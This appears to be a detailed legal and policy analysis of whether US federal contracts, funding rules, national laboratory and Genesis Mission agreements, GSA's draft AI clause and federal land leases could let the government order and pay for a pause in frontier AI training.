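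Anthropic's November share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If a pause lowered that valuation by 1%, Anthropic's owners would lose $15 billion, more than the entire estimate of idle costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company that believes this would put a very high price on a 90-day pause.

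No standard formula covers such a loss. It would also be very hard to measure, because nobody can observe how the developer would have done without the pause. The loss would be smaller if every leading developer had to stop at the same time, but the government would then have to pay idle costs for each of them. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

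### Where the money would come from

An agency would normally pay an equitable adjustment from the appropriation that funds the contract. That appropriation may be enough to cover a claim of $2.8 million. But on the estimate above, a 90-day pause at Anthropic would cost roughly $70 million to $100 million a day, so even the full $200 million ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement would cover only two or three days.

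The agency might be able to move money from other programs within limits set by Congress, but it can spend appropriations only for the purposes Congress specified. Its lawyers would have to decide whether it can use money for buying AI research to pay a company not to train its own commercial model.

If the agency refuses to pay and the contractor wins its case, the Treasury can pay from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for judgments against the government. This helps the contractor get its money sooner, but the agency must then reimburse the Treasury for contract claims, and so still pays for the pause.

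A more basic problem is that the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from spending or promising money before Congress has provided it, unless another law allows them to. Officials who violate the act can lose their jobs, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

An agency generally can't promise to pay a developer "whatever the pause costs". The Government Accountability Office has long objected to open-ended promises to cover another party's losses, because nobody can know in advance whether the appropriation will be large enough. A promise with a fixed maximum is much safer, provided the agency has the money.

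The ordinary stop-work clause is easier to reconcile with the act because the officer decides whether to issue an order and can estimate the cost first. Before signing a contract change that raises the price, the officer generally needs confirmation that funds are available. Many cost-reimbursement contracts also limit the government's liability to the money it has allotted so far. If a stop costs more than that, the contractor may have to pay the rest unless the agency adds funds.

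Even if Congress agreed to set aside billions of dollars for a possible AI pause, the money might expire before it was needed. Many appropriations for operations expire after one year, and the Pentagon can usually make new commitments with its research money for only two. An agency could instead promise to pay if Congress later provides the money, but the developer would have to stop work before knowing whether Congress would fund the payment.

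Congress could also pass a law that permits a larger or open-ended commitment. It did something similar for defense contractors in 1958 with Public Law 85-804, which allows certain agencies to protect them against losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks, even when the eventual cost could exceed available appropriations. That protection was designed for accidents, so compensating a developer for idle chips would probably require a new law.

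## Do the agreements AI developers have signed since 2024 allow a paid stop?

No published agreement between the US government and a frontier AI developer appears to let the government pause the developer's work and pay for the delay. The Pentagon's agreements might allow this, but the government has blacked out important parts of them. The table lists the main agreements since 2024.

| Developer | Date | Legal form | Ceiling | Obligation | Work |
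|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | August 2024 | Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | None announced | None announced | Government tests of new models |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Pentagon other transaction agreement | $200 million | $1,999,999 | AI prototypes for military and office use |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Pentagon other transaction agreement | $200 million | $1,999,998 | Same |
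| Google | July 2025 | Pentagon other transaction agreement | $200 million | $1,999,998 | Same |
| xAI | July 2025 | Pentagon other transaction agreement | $200 million | $1,999,998 | Same |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | August and September 2025 | Commercial offers through the General Services Administration (GSA) | None | Depends on orders | Chatbots for $1 or less per agency |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Cyber Command other transaction agreement | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | "AI platform training" |
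| OpenAI, xAI | February 2026 | OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement; xAI's form is not public | Not public | Not public | Use on classified networks |
| Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (now the owner of xAI) | May 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Use on classified networks |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Commercial offer through GSA | None | Depends on orders | ChatGPT with no license fee and half-price usage |

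### Testing without a purchase

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute, a government testing body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could examine the models and suggest safety improvements. When it announced the agreements, the institute mentioned no payment and no power to delay a release.

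The testing agreements are the most relevant to the worry behind an AI pause, because the testers might be the first officials to notice that a new model is dangerous. But the government isn't buying anything under them, so there is no contract price that an equitable adjustment could change. If the test results were alarming, the institute could warn the company and the rest of the government, but the company would decide whether to wait.

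### About $2 million each

The Pentagon's agreements involve money, though much less than the headlines suggested. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced four awards, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself (CDAO, 2025).

*Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, gives an obligation of $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and a firm called AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity xAI used, since CDAO named only four winners and the records identify the other three.

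OpenAI's agreement, signed a month earlier, started at the same amount. According to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal record, amendments had raised the total by one dollar and moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 by the end of March 2026.

The award list gives July 2026 as the expected completion date for the other three companies, but Anthropic says its agreement lasts two years. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* likewise gives an end date of July 14, 2027, for Anthropic, and its *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* gives the same date for Google. Both records date from August 2025, so the Pentagon may have added money since.

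On these figures, the Pentagon had committed just under $8 million, or about $2 million per company, against combined ceilings of $800 million. If each company's work were spread evenly over two years, a 90-day stop would hold up about $250,000 of it. On the estimate in the previous section, the whole $2 million would pay for pausing development at Anthropic for about half an hour.

The agreements are also for a "fixed amount", so the Pentagon pays an agreed sum for agreed results and does not reimburse the company's costs. If the Pentagon stopped the work for a month, it would have no running record of what the company was spending. Unless the two sides had already written down a method for pricing the delay, they would have to argue about the price afterward.

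OpenAI's agreement with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, has a smaller stated value but committed more money. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that Cyber Command obligated the full $3.5 million at the start, for a year ending on October 15, 2026. The work is described as "AI platform training", which probably meant teaching Cyber Command's staff to use OpenAI's products rather than training a model, because the purchasing code is for education and training services.

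Almost nobody noticed this agreement at first. Poulson writes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that this was partly because other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website. They used to appear in a second database that anyone could search, but the government has been moving that data to a site that requires a login. The table may therefore be missing agreements, especially small ones.

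### What the Pentagon has released

Because these are other transaction agreements, the Pentagon can order a stop only if the parties negotiated for that right. The signed agreements would show whether they did, but only parts of them are public.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers. The news site obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The papers, many of them heavily redacted, cover the four 2025 agreements and some later amendments.

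Under all four agreements, the companies supply software and also advise the Pentagon. They brief it on how their models perform, comment on its AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. They also forecast risks because, according to the contracts, they can see the next wave of models coming and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

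The Pentagon has therefore already paid for early warnings about future models. It is much less clear what it can do after receiving one. The Intercept's article does not mention a right to stop work in any of the four agreements, or describe how either side can end them.

This is only weak evidence that no such right exists. The reporters were mainly interested in weapons and surveillance, and a standard stop-work paragraph would not have been very newsworthy. An unusual one might also be in the redacted text. In the amendment that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026, to put its models on classified networks, the government blacked out an entire section titled "System Oversight".

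That title could cover a power to suspend the system, but it could also cover rules on who reads the system's logs or on the OpenAI engineers whom the same amendment places inside military units. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers for Google or xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. The older papers are weak evidence of what Google and xAI signed in 2026.

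The government also withheld its descriptions of the products it added to the agreements over time. It cited military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality.

Even the Pentagon has been inconsistent about which text is in force. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled P00003, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed to the reporters that this was the signed contract. Hours later, after they had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation, and the government eventually called the document a draft. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it.

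That dispute was not about stopping work, but a similar mix-up during an emergency would be serious. An agreements officer who wants to halt work needs to know within hours whether the signed version allows it, and a developer that doubted the order would ask to see the clause that permits it.

Less is public about the deals of May 2026. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, lists the eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Warren complains that Congress has received no details except that the companies allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asks for the full contract language by July 20 and asks whether all eight agreed to the same terms.

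OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes part of the agreement, including a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring people in the United States. This ban limits how the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models, whereas a stop-work right would limit the work OpenAI may do for the Pentagon. Public debate over these contracts has been almost entirely about limits on the Pentagon's use of the models, so it is not surprising that nobody has reported on stop-work rights.

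Without a stop-work right, the Pentagon would still have some control through its budget. It had committed only about 1% of each agreement's ceiling, and the companies can't collect the rest unless it adds money. If it declined to fund the next phase, the prototype work would probably wind down. But the Pentagon would owe the developer nothing for that halt, and the developer could continue all its other work.

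### The Energy Department's sample agreement

The fullest public example of stop terms in a recent AI agreement is in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). The department posted these templates in July 2026 for teams it would fund under its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, partly through what it calls "self-improving AI models". The templates are starting points for negotiation, and none is a signed agreement with a frontier AI developer, but they show what a federal agency proposes when it writes its own terms for AI work.

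One version pays a fixed sum for each milestone, and another reimburses costs. The milestone version gives the department several ways to halt a project:

| What the department can do | When | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold approval of the next milestone | The last one falls short, or money runs out | Payment for accepted milestones |
| Restrict people, data or the scope of the project | A security review finds a risk of foreign influence | No payment specified, and no appeal |
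| Have a national laboratory stop the developer's activities there | The developer breaks safety, security or environmental rules | No payment specified |
| Terminate for a missed milestone or serious breach | After notice, in the case of a breach | The department may keep any money it has not paid out |
| Terminate without a reason | On 30 days' notice | A partial payment, if the agreements officer approves one |

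Only the laboratory's power resembles a stop-work order. The laboratory may "issue an order stopping all or any part of" the developer's activities there, which presumably include work on the laboratory's supercomputers. A separate template for agreements between a developer and the company that runs a laboratory includes the same power.

But the laboratory can order a stop only after the developer has broken a rule. If a model behaved in a frightening way but the company had followed every procedure, the laboratory could not use this power. The order also has no time limit, and the developer has no stated right to compensation. The power is closer to a safety inspector's authority to close a building site than to a customer's request to wait.

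The articles on changes, disputes and termination contain no general right to suspend work. If a developer breaks the agreement, the sample refers to remedies listed in a federal regulation. Any suspension under those remedies would be a response to the breach, so it would not be a paid pause either.

The department can terminate an agreement at any time without giving a reason, but it may pay the developer little or nothing. Suppose a developer has done 40% of the work toward a $1 million milestone when the department gives notice. The developer can invoice for $400,000. The agreements officer then decides "if and how much" to pay, and the developer has agreed in advance to receive nothing else.

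Another paragraph removes the government's liability for expenses that early termination causes, such as the cost of canceling a lease on computing equipment. The government also doesn't owe lost profits, and the department's total liability can't exceed the amount due under the current milestone. Under the FAR stop-work clause, by contrast, the same developer could claim the reasonable cost of a stop and then finish the project.

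A developer that thinks it received too little can appeal to the department's senior procurement executive, whose decision is final within the department. The department that saved money by ending the project therefore also decides how much the developer is paid, unless the dispute goes to court.

The sample agreement allows either side to leave on 30 days' notice. If a pause clause were added, a developer that received a 90-day pause order could give notice on the first day and no longer be bound by the agreement by day 31. To prevent this, the clause would have to limit the developer's right to leave during a pause, or at least state that the pause continues after the agreement ends.

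The sample also contains a kind of automatic hold on release. Under the accompanying data agreement, the parties must carry out a safety assessment before they release any model that could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The assessment includes red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The hold applies without anyone ordering a stop, but the team can keep developing the model in the meantime.

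Older Pentagon templates have similar terms for ending a project. DARPA's model prototype agreement lets either side end the work, after consulting the other, if the results no longer seem likely to justify the expense. The two then negotiate what remains to be paid. The Energy Department's sample agreement has a nearly identical option alongside its 30-day exit. The Defense Department's guide to other transactions leaves most such terms to the negotiators.

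The agencies that write these agreements have given much more thought to getting out of a project that is failing than to pausing one that is succeeding too quickly, which is the purpose of an AI pause. Nothing prevents them from adding a paid stop. Two experienced contract lawyers could probably draft a simple one in an afternoon, though agreeing on the price would take longer.

### Why commercial contracts normally lack the clause

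Most federal employees who use a chatbot at work do so under a commercial contract. Under prices GSA negotiated in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to agencies for $1 for a year, while Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents.

Pricing has since shifted toward charging for use. GSA announced in September 2026 that agencies would have discounted access to ChatGPT for more than two years. The discount waives the license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*.

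The terms of a commercial contract come mainly from one clause, FAR 52.212-4, which covers inspection, payment, delay, termination and other matters. It has no paragraph on stopping work temporarily. An agency can add the stop-work clause separately, but the FAR discourages terms that differ from what private customers usually accept, and few software companies let a customer order them to stop work and then charge that customer for the delay.

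Agencies also have little need for the clause when they buy a finished product. An agency with doubts about a chatbot can tell its employees to stop using it.

Under a contract priced by usage, an agency can stop sending questions to the model at almost no cost. It needs no order or approval, and no 90-day limit applies. But this barely affects the developer, because its other customers keep using the model and its researchers keep working on the next one.

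An agency can instead end the contract, since the standard commercial clause does allow termination for convenience. The contractor must stop work immediately. The agency then owes it a share of the price equal to the share of the work done, which would be 50 cents six months into one of the $1 offers. The agency also owes reasonable charges that resulted from the termination.

The vendor's own terms may offer another way to leave a contract. OpenAI's terms for government customers who buy through Carahsoft, a large software reseller, let a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer has five business days to decide and must give 30 days' notice. This option doesn't help an official who is worried that the new version can do too much.

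A stop-work order is also harder to apply when an agency buys a model through a reseller, because the agency's contract is with the reseller and the developer is only a supplier. The order would go to the reseller, which trains no models, and could bind the developer only as far as the developer's agreement with the reseller allowed.

### Orders that cite a missing clause

Officials do not always check whether a contract has a stop-work clause before they order a stop. USAID's mass stop-work orders of early 2025 probably reached some companies whose contracts had no such clause.

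If a commercial contract has no stop-work clause, an order to stop may have no legal force, because the agency can't change the contract on its own. But a contractor that keeps working may not have its work accepted or paid for, and it will have annoyed its customer. The sensible response is usually to ask the contracting officer in writing which clause authorizes the order. The contractor can then offer to sign a short agreement that suspends the work and sets out who pays.

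If the officer insists on a stop without the right to order one, the contractor may still recover money. Every federal contract carries an implied duty not to interfere with the other side's performance, and the contractor could claim that the stop breached that duty. A breach claim can include profit the company would have earned on that contract, which an equitable adjustment for a delay might not.

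The government might argue that it could have terminated the contract for convenience, and that the developer should get no more than a termination would have paid. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument when an agency canceled work without using the proper clause. It applies less well when the agency restarts the work a month later. Either way, the two sides could litigate for years over a stop that lasted weeks, and the developer would have had to decide whether to comply without any assurance of payment.

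### Would a court supply the missing clause?

The Christian doctrine, under which courts supply a missing compulsory clause, comes from *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, a 1963 decision of the Court of Claims. The Army had canceled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, after deciding to deactivate the base. The contract had no termination for convenience clause, so the builder asked for the profit it would have made on the whole project, more than $5 million. The court held that regulations had required the clause, treated the contract as if it included one, and denied the builder that profit.

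Later decisions settled that the doctrine applies only if the regulations require the clause and the clause expresses an important or deeply rooted part of federal purchasing policy. A court applies the doctrine even if both sides forgot the clause or deliberately left it out.

The stop-work clause fails the first condition because it is optional, so an officer who leaves it out has followed the rules. The second condition is more debatable, since the government could argue that pausing work is a basic power of a public customer, almost as old as the power to terminate. But the clause has to meet both conditions.

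Showing that an agency had used the wrong kind of contract would not help either. In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Army had bought two prefabricated buildings using a commercial contract form that lacked the usual requirement for bonds to guarantee the work. It later demanded the bonds, and the builder sought payment for the two-year delay that followed. The Federal Circuit decided that the contracts were really for construction, and read in the bond requirements because they are compulsory in construction contracts.

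An agency might similarly argue that a supposed chatbot subscription was really a contract to develop a custom model, and so should not have used the short commercial terms. A court might well agree, but the contract would still lack a stop-work clause, because that clause is optional in ordinary development contracts too.

The argument does not apply to other transaction agreements, because the FAR can't make any of its clauses compulsory in them. If the Pentagon did not negotiate a right to stop OpenAI's work, a court is very unlikely to read one into the agreement.

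### GSA's draft AI clause

One draft rule would have put a form of stop into commercial AI contracts. On March 6, 2026, GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a clause that contracting officers would have to insert when they buy AI through GSA. Most of it concerns the ownership and protection of government data, but it would also let the government "suspend use of the AI System" for as long as performance problems remain unsolved.

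This is a right to stop using a product. The agency could switch off a chatbot that gave false answers, but it could not tell the developer to stop improving the chatbot. A suspension that lasts until the system performs better gives the developer a reason to keep improving it. The draft sets no time limit on a suspension. It also does not mention compensation, so a vendor with a fixed monthly fee might ask to be paid while the agency objected that it was receiving no service.

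Other parts of the draft would be more useful to someone planning a pause. The government could run its own automated tests on the deployed system at any time, including safety tests. The contractor would have seven days to report a change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails. It would also have to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. An agency would then have some warning and time, though the new version would already exist.

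The draft also dealt with the reseller problem by making the contractor responsible for any company that supplied the AI system, even one that had not signed the contract. It took priority over the vendor's usual commercial terms if the two conflicted. GSA evidently believed it could impose special conditions on AI companies without abandoning the commercial form.

The companies objected, and GSA published a new version on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, trace the March draft to a planned update of GSA's main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. The revised clause has a narrower title and scope. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it applies only to GSA contracts under which a large language model processes government data, but it gives those contractors more detailed duties. Venable,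 in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), still expects substantial obligations for contractors.

Several changes favor the companies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. The new version also caps what a contractor may owe for shutting a system down, while the March draft set no cap. If ordinary data rules met this much resistance, a clause that let GSA halt a developer's research would meet much more.

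Comments on the clause closed on August 3, 2026. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026), GSA may now adopt it through a deviation from its own purchasing rules, through formal rulemaking, or both. The choice could matter if an officer later forgot to include the clause in a contract. Under the March draft, officers "must" insert the clause, which is the kind of wording the Christian doctrine requires. If GSA adopted a mandatory clause through formal rulemaking, the government could reasonably argue that it applies even to contracts that omit it. The argument would be weaker for a deviation, because courts are less willing to treat an agency's internal instructions as law that binds a contractor.

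## Could a contract stop reach the training of a new model?

A stop-work order covers only "the work called for by this contract", so it can halt the training of a new model only if the contract calls for that training. No published agreement with a frontier AI developer clearly does. Investors and commercial customers pay for a typical frontier training run, and the government's purchase of access to the finished model doesn't make that training contract work, much less the training of the next model.

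Most federal purchases of AI resemble buying ordinary trucks from a dealer. An agency that buys 200 of them can cancel the delivery, but the factory will keep making trucks for everyone else. If the agency had instead ordered trucks built to its own design, it could stop the factory from building them.

### What a contract "calls for"

The limit is less clear when a contract promises a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a developer agrees to give an agency each new model within 30 days of its release. The agency could argue that the developer can't deliver a new model without training one, so the contract calls for the training. The developer would reply that it promised only access, and that it would have trained the model anyway.

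The developer probably has the better argument. FAR accounting rules separate a contractor's independent research from research "required in the performance of a contract". In *ATK Thiokol v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that this phrase covers only research the contract specifically requires. ATK had upgraded a rocket motor it was selling to Mitsubishi, and the court let it treat the upgrade as its own research. The case concerned overhead charges, so it doesn't settle what the stop-work clause means, but a developer would cite it.

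Agencies often pay a share of a contractor's independent research through overhead on cost-reimbursement contracts. This doesn't bring the research under the stop-work clause, because the same accounting rules in the FAR define independent research as work that no contract requires. That definition weakens any argument that paying a share gives an agency a stake in the research and therefore a right to stop it.

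A contracting officer also can't add the training to the contract in order to stop it. The usual changes clause permits only changes within the contract's general scope. An order that brought a multibillion-dollar training run into a contract for office chatbots would be far outside that scope.

### When a subsidiary signs

The company that signs a federal agreement may not be the one that trains the models. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* lists OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the signatory of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. Google signed through Google Public Sector LLC, and xAI apparently used a separate company too.

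In general, a subsidiary's contract does not bind its parent. The Supreme Court called this separation a basic principle of corporate law in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant. Courts make exceptions when an owner has used a subsidiary for fraud or a similar abuse, but having a separate company for government sales is not abusive. It helps keep security clearances and federal paperwork away from the rest of the business.

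The government would have a stronger case if the parent had signed the agreement too, or if the subsidiary had signed as its agent. Otherwise, a stop-work order to OpenAI Public Sector LLC would bind only that company. The subsidiary might have to stop ordering services from its parent, but the parent could continue training.

Agencies sometimes ask a parent company to guarantee a subsidiary's performance, but the usual guarantee wouldn't help much here. It commits the parent to making sure the contract work gets done, whereas a pause would require the parent to stop its own work.

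The government could put some indirect pressure on the parent, because an official who debars a subsidiary can extend the ban to its affiliates after giving them notice and a chance to respond. But debarment is for misconduct or a serious failure to perform, and a parent that never promised to stop training has done nothing wrong by continuing. Having the parent sign any pause clause from the start would be much simpler.

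The three cases below assume that the parent has signed the contract and that it contains the stop-work clause. The only remaining question is how much work the order would stop.

### Case 1: a subscription to a finished model

If an agency pays for its employees to use a chatbot and the contracting officer issues a stop-work order, the employees lose access. A few of the developer's staff stop setting up accounts and answering the agency's questions. Nothing changes for the developer's other customers or its researchers.

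A stop-work order would do the developer almost no harm and would barely slow AI development, because the developer would use the chips that had served the agency to serve other customers. If the agency had sent one in every thousand of the questions handled by a company that, like Anthropic, spends less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers, the stop would free about 0.03% of the company's computing. That is too little to speed up a training run noticeably.

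### Case 2: a prototype that adapts an existing model

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is the best-documented example. OpenAI (2025) describes it as a pilot program to find and test uses for frontier AI, such as improving health care for service members, making purchasing data easier to examine and supporting cyber defense. The company also offers agencies custom models for national security on a limited basis.

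Customizing a model often involves fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on specialized data. A stop-work order could halt this training, and it would also halt the testing and the engineers' work with the agency. But the original model would stay on sale, and training of its successor would continue.

The government could try to read such an agreement as covering the training of a new model, but a judge would probably conclude that the Pentagon was paying OpenAI to apply its models. According to the public description, OpenAI will "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities", which might sound like training. But the Pentagon's $2 million is far too little for a frontier training run, and officials classified the purchase under code DA10, which agencies use for business software delivered over the internet.

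The stop would free some engineers who fine-tune and test models for an agency. They can do the same work on commercial products, and they may be in short supply. Computing hardware on a classified network is harder to move, because a company can't simply connect it to its commercial data center. The developer's private work might go slightly faster during the stop.

### Case 3: an agreement that pays for training

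If the government pays a developer to train a new model from scratch, and the contract describes the training run, the stop-work clause clearly applies. When the order arrives, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained model, and shuts down the run. It can later restart from the checkpoint with little lost work.

The order would also stop any data preparation and testing that the contract calls for. It wouldn't stop the developer's other training runs, and those could speed up.

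Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips. It uses 10,000 for the government's model, 60,000 for its own next model and the rest to serve customers. To hold down the cost of the stop, it moves the 10,000 idle chips to its own model:

| | Before the stop | During the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Government's model | 10,000 chips | 0 |
| Developer's own next model | 60,000 chips | 70,000 chips |
| Serving customers | 30,000 chips | 30,000 chips |

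Over 90 days, the private run gains 900,000 chip-days of computing, as much as its original 60,000 chips provide in 15 days. The private model could therefore be ready up to two weeks early. In practice the gain would be smaller, because chips added in the middle of a run are hard to use with full efficiency. The stop would still have served its purpose if the agency was worried about something specific to the government's model, such as its training data, but would have made things slightly worse if the agency was worried about powerful AI in general.

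The developer might also try to continue the stopped run by copying the checkpoint, renaming the copy and training it at its own expense. A shipyard ordered to stop building a Navy ship can't do this, because it can't copy the half-finished ship. Contractors often keep ownership of software they develop for the government, which gets broad rights to use it, so the developer would have a serious argument that it was free to train the copy. The agency would reply that the developer was still doing the work it had been told to stop. Contract lawyers could avoid this dispute by specifying whether a stop-work order covers copies.

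The government wouldn't necessarily have to pay for the whole training run to be able to stop it. The stop-work clause covers the work the contract describes, whoever pays for it. If the contract called for the entire run, an order could halt all of it even if the developer had agreed to bear 95% of the cost. Cost-sharing is therefore a potentially cheap way to gain a right to pause, but a developer's lawyers would probably insist that the contract cover only a separate piece of work, such as the final tuning for government users.

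No published agreement with a frontier AI developer takes this form. The government contributes to AI development in other ways, through its laboratories, research awards and land, and these contributions might give it some power to stop work.

### National laboratory computers and staff

The Department of Energy owns most of the national laboratories, but private contractors run them. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section F.3* contains the full stop-work clause, in the version for cost-reimbursement contracts. The department could therefore order the company that runs Brookhaven, on Long Island, to stop work for 90 days, including any work with an outside AI developer that the laboratory does under its operating contract.

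The order would bind the laboratory's operator. A developer training a model on the laboratory's supercomputer would lose its computing time but could continue from its latest checkpoint in a commercial data center. The operator would receive the equitable adjustment, and the developer would get only what its own agreement with the laboratory provided.

The national laboratories may not do much frontier training. In 2025, OpenAI was deploying its models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to speed up scientific research. Those projects used finished models, as in the subscription case.

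The laboratories' computers are also small by AI industry standards. El Capitan, the Livermore machine that became the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2024, draws about 30 megawatts. OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio would have room for more than 250 such machines. Solstice, which the department announced in 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 NVIDIA chips but would still probably be only 2% or 3% the size of the Ohio campus. The laboratories' share of a frontier developer's total computing is therefore probably close to zero.

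The laboratories' staff may matter more than their computers. Some staff help developers test whether a model could assist with biological or nuclear weapons, which requires knowledge that few AI companies have. A stop-work order that covered these experts could remove a safety check while the developer continued training. An agency that wanted a pause for safety should exempt them.

### Genesis Mission awards

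An awardee's duties under a Genesis Mission award come from its list of milestones. If a milestone is a model that designs enzymes, the department can hold up the training of that model. These awards look more promising as a way to reach training because the opening paragraph of the department's sample agreement says the program will develop "self-improving AI models", but that language doesn't add to the awardee's duties.

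The projects so far are mostly scientific. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports awards that brought the first year's total to 297 projects, including 12 larger awards worth a total of $159 million. Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads one of the 12, a simulation of its experimental fusion device. The University of California San Diego leads another, which will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models on it. MIT, Harvard and two national laboratories lead others. None of these organizations is a frontier AI developer, although a frontier developer could take part as a partner or supply a model.

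The 12 awards combined would pay for about a day and a half of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate. Halting all of them could seriously harm fusion research or plant biology, but it would barely affect the most capable general-purpose models.

Besides the powers to withhold milestone approval and to stop work at a laboratory, the Department of Energy's sample terms include two possible ways to pause a project. The first is a "go / no-go review" that each project faces after six months. This is the clearer of the two, but it happens on a fixed date, which is unlikely to coincide with a model doing something alarming. The second is "temporary intervention in unusual circumstances to correct deficiencies", which the department lists as part of its normal oversight. An official alarmed by a model might try to use that phrase to justify a short halt, but it is a weak basis because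 the agreement doesn't define an intervention, set a time limit or provide any payment. It would also be hard to call a model deficient if the concern is that it works too well.

The signed agreements may differ from the sample. If a frontier AI developer accepted an award that made training a new general-purpose model a milestone, the government would have real influence over that training run, but still none over the developer's other runs.

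### Data centers on federal land

The Energy Department is offering land at its old nuclear sites for AI data centers far larger than its laboratories' computers. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes projects at three sites, in Kentucky, Ohio and South Carolina.

Only the campus near Portsmouth, Ohio, is known to have a frontier AI developer as a tenant. OpenAI signed 17 leases there in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. At Paducah, Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the campus, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). At Savannah River, South Carolina, the department had only chosen a company to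 negotiate with when World Nuclear News published *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

| Site | Planned size | Site developer | AI tenant | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | About 8 GW for OpenAI | SB Energy | OpenAI | Building leases signed in August 2026; county agreement still unsigned in November |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Brookfield | None announced by July 2026 | Developer chosen in July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
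| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Amentum | None announced by July 2026 | Lease negotiations |

None of these sites provides any of a frontier developer's computing yet. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in Ohio to be ready in 2028 (Forster 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's total computing at about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, and the Ohio leases would add roughly four times that when the campus is complete. By the early 2030s, a right to halt work on this campus could affect a large part of OpenAI's training.

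The government's position as a landlord is weaker than the official announcements suggest. The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (April 2026) placed the data center "on leased land" at the federal site, but a federal permitting notice, SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, places it next to the site. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, found that SB Energy had told investors that most of the 17 buildings would not be on the department's property. The buildings would average 472 megawatts each. If only two of them ended up on federal land, a landlord's order could reach about 12% of the campus, and OpenAI could move its most important training to the other 15.

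The agreements also form a chain, which raises the subsidiary problem again. The department leases land to SB Energy, which will build, own and operate the data centers, as its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, explains in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). According to Salley, SB Energy then leases each building to an OpenAI affiliate. To halt a training run, the department would need a right against SB Energy, which would need a matching right against the affiliate, and the affiliate would need control over the run.

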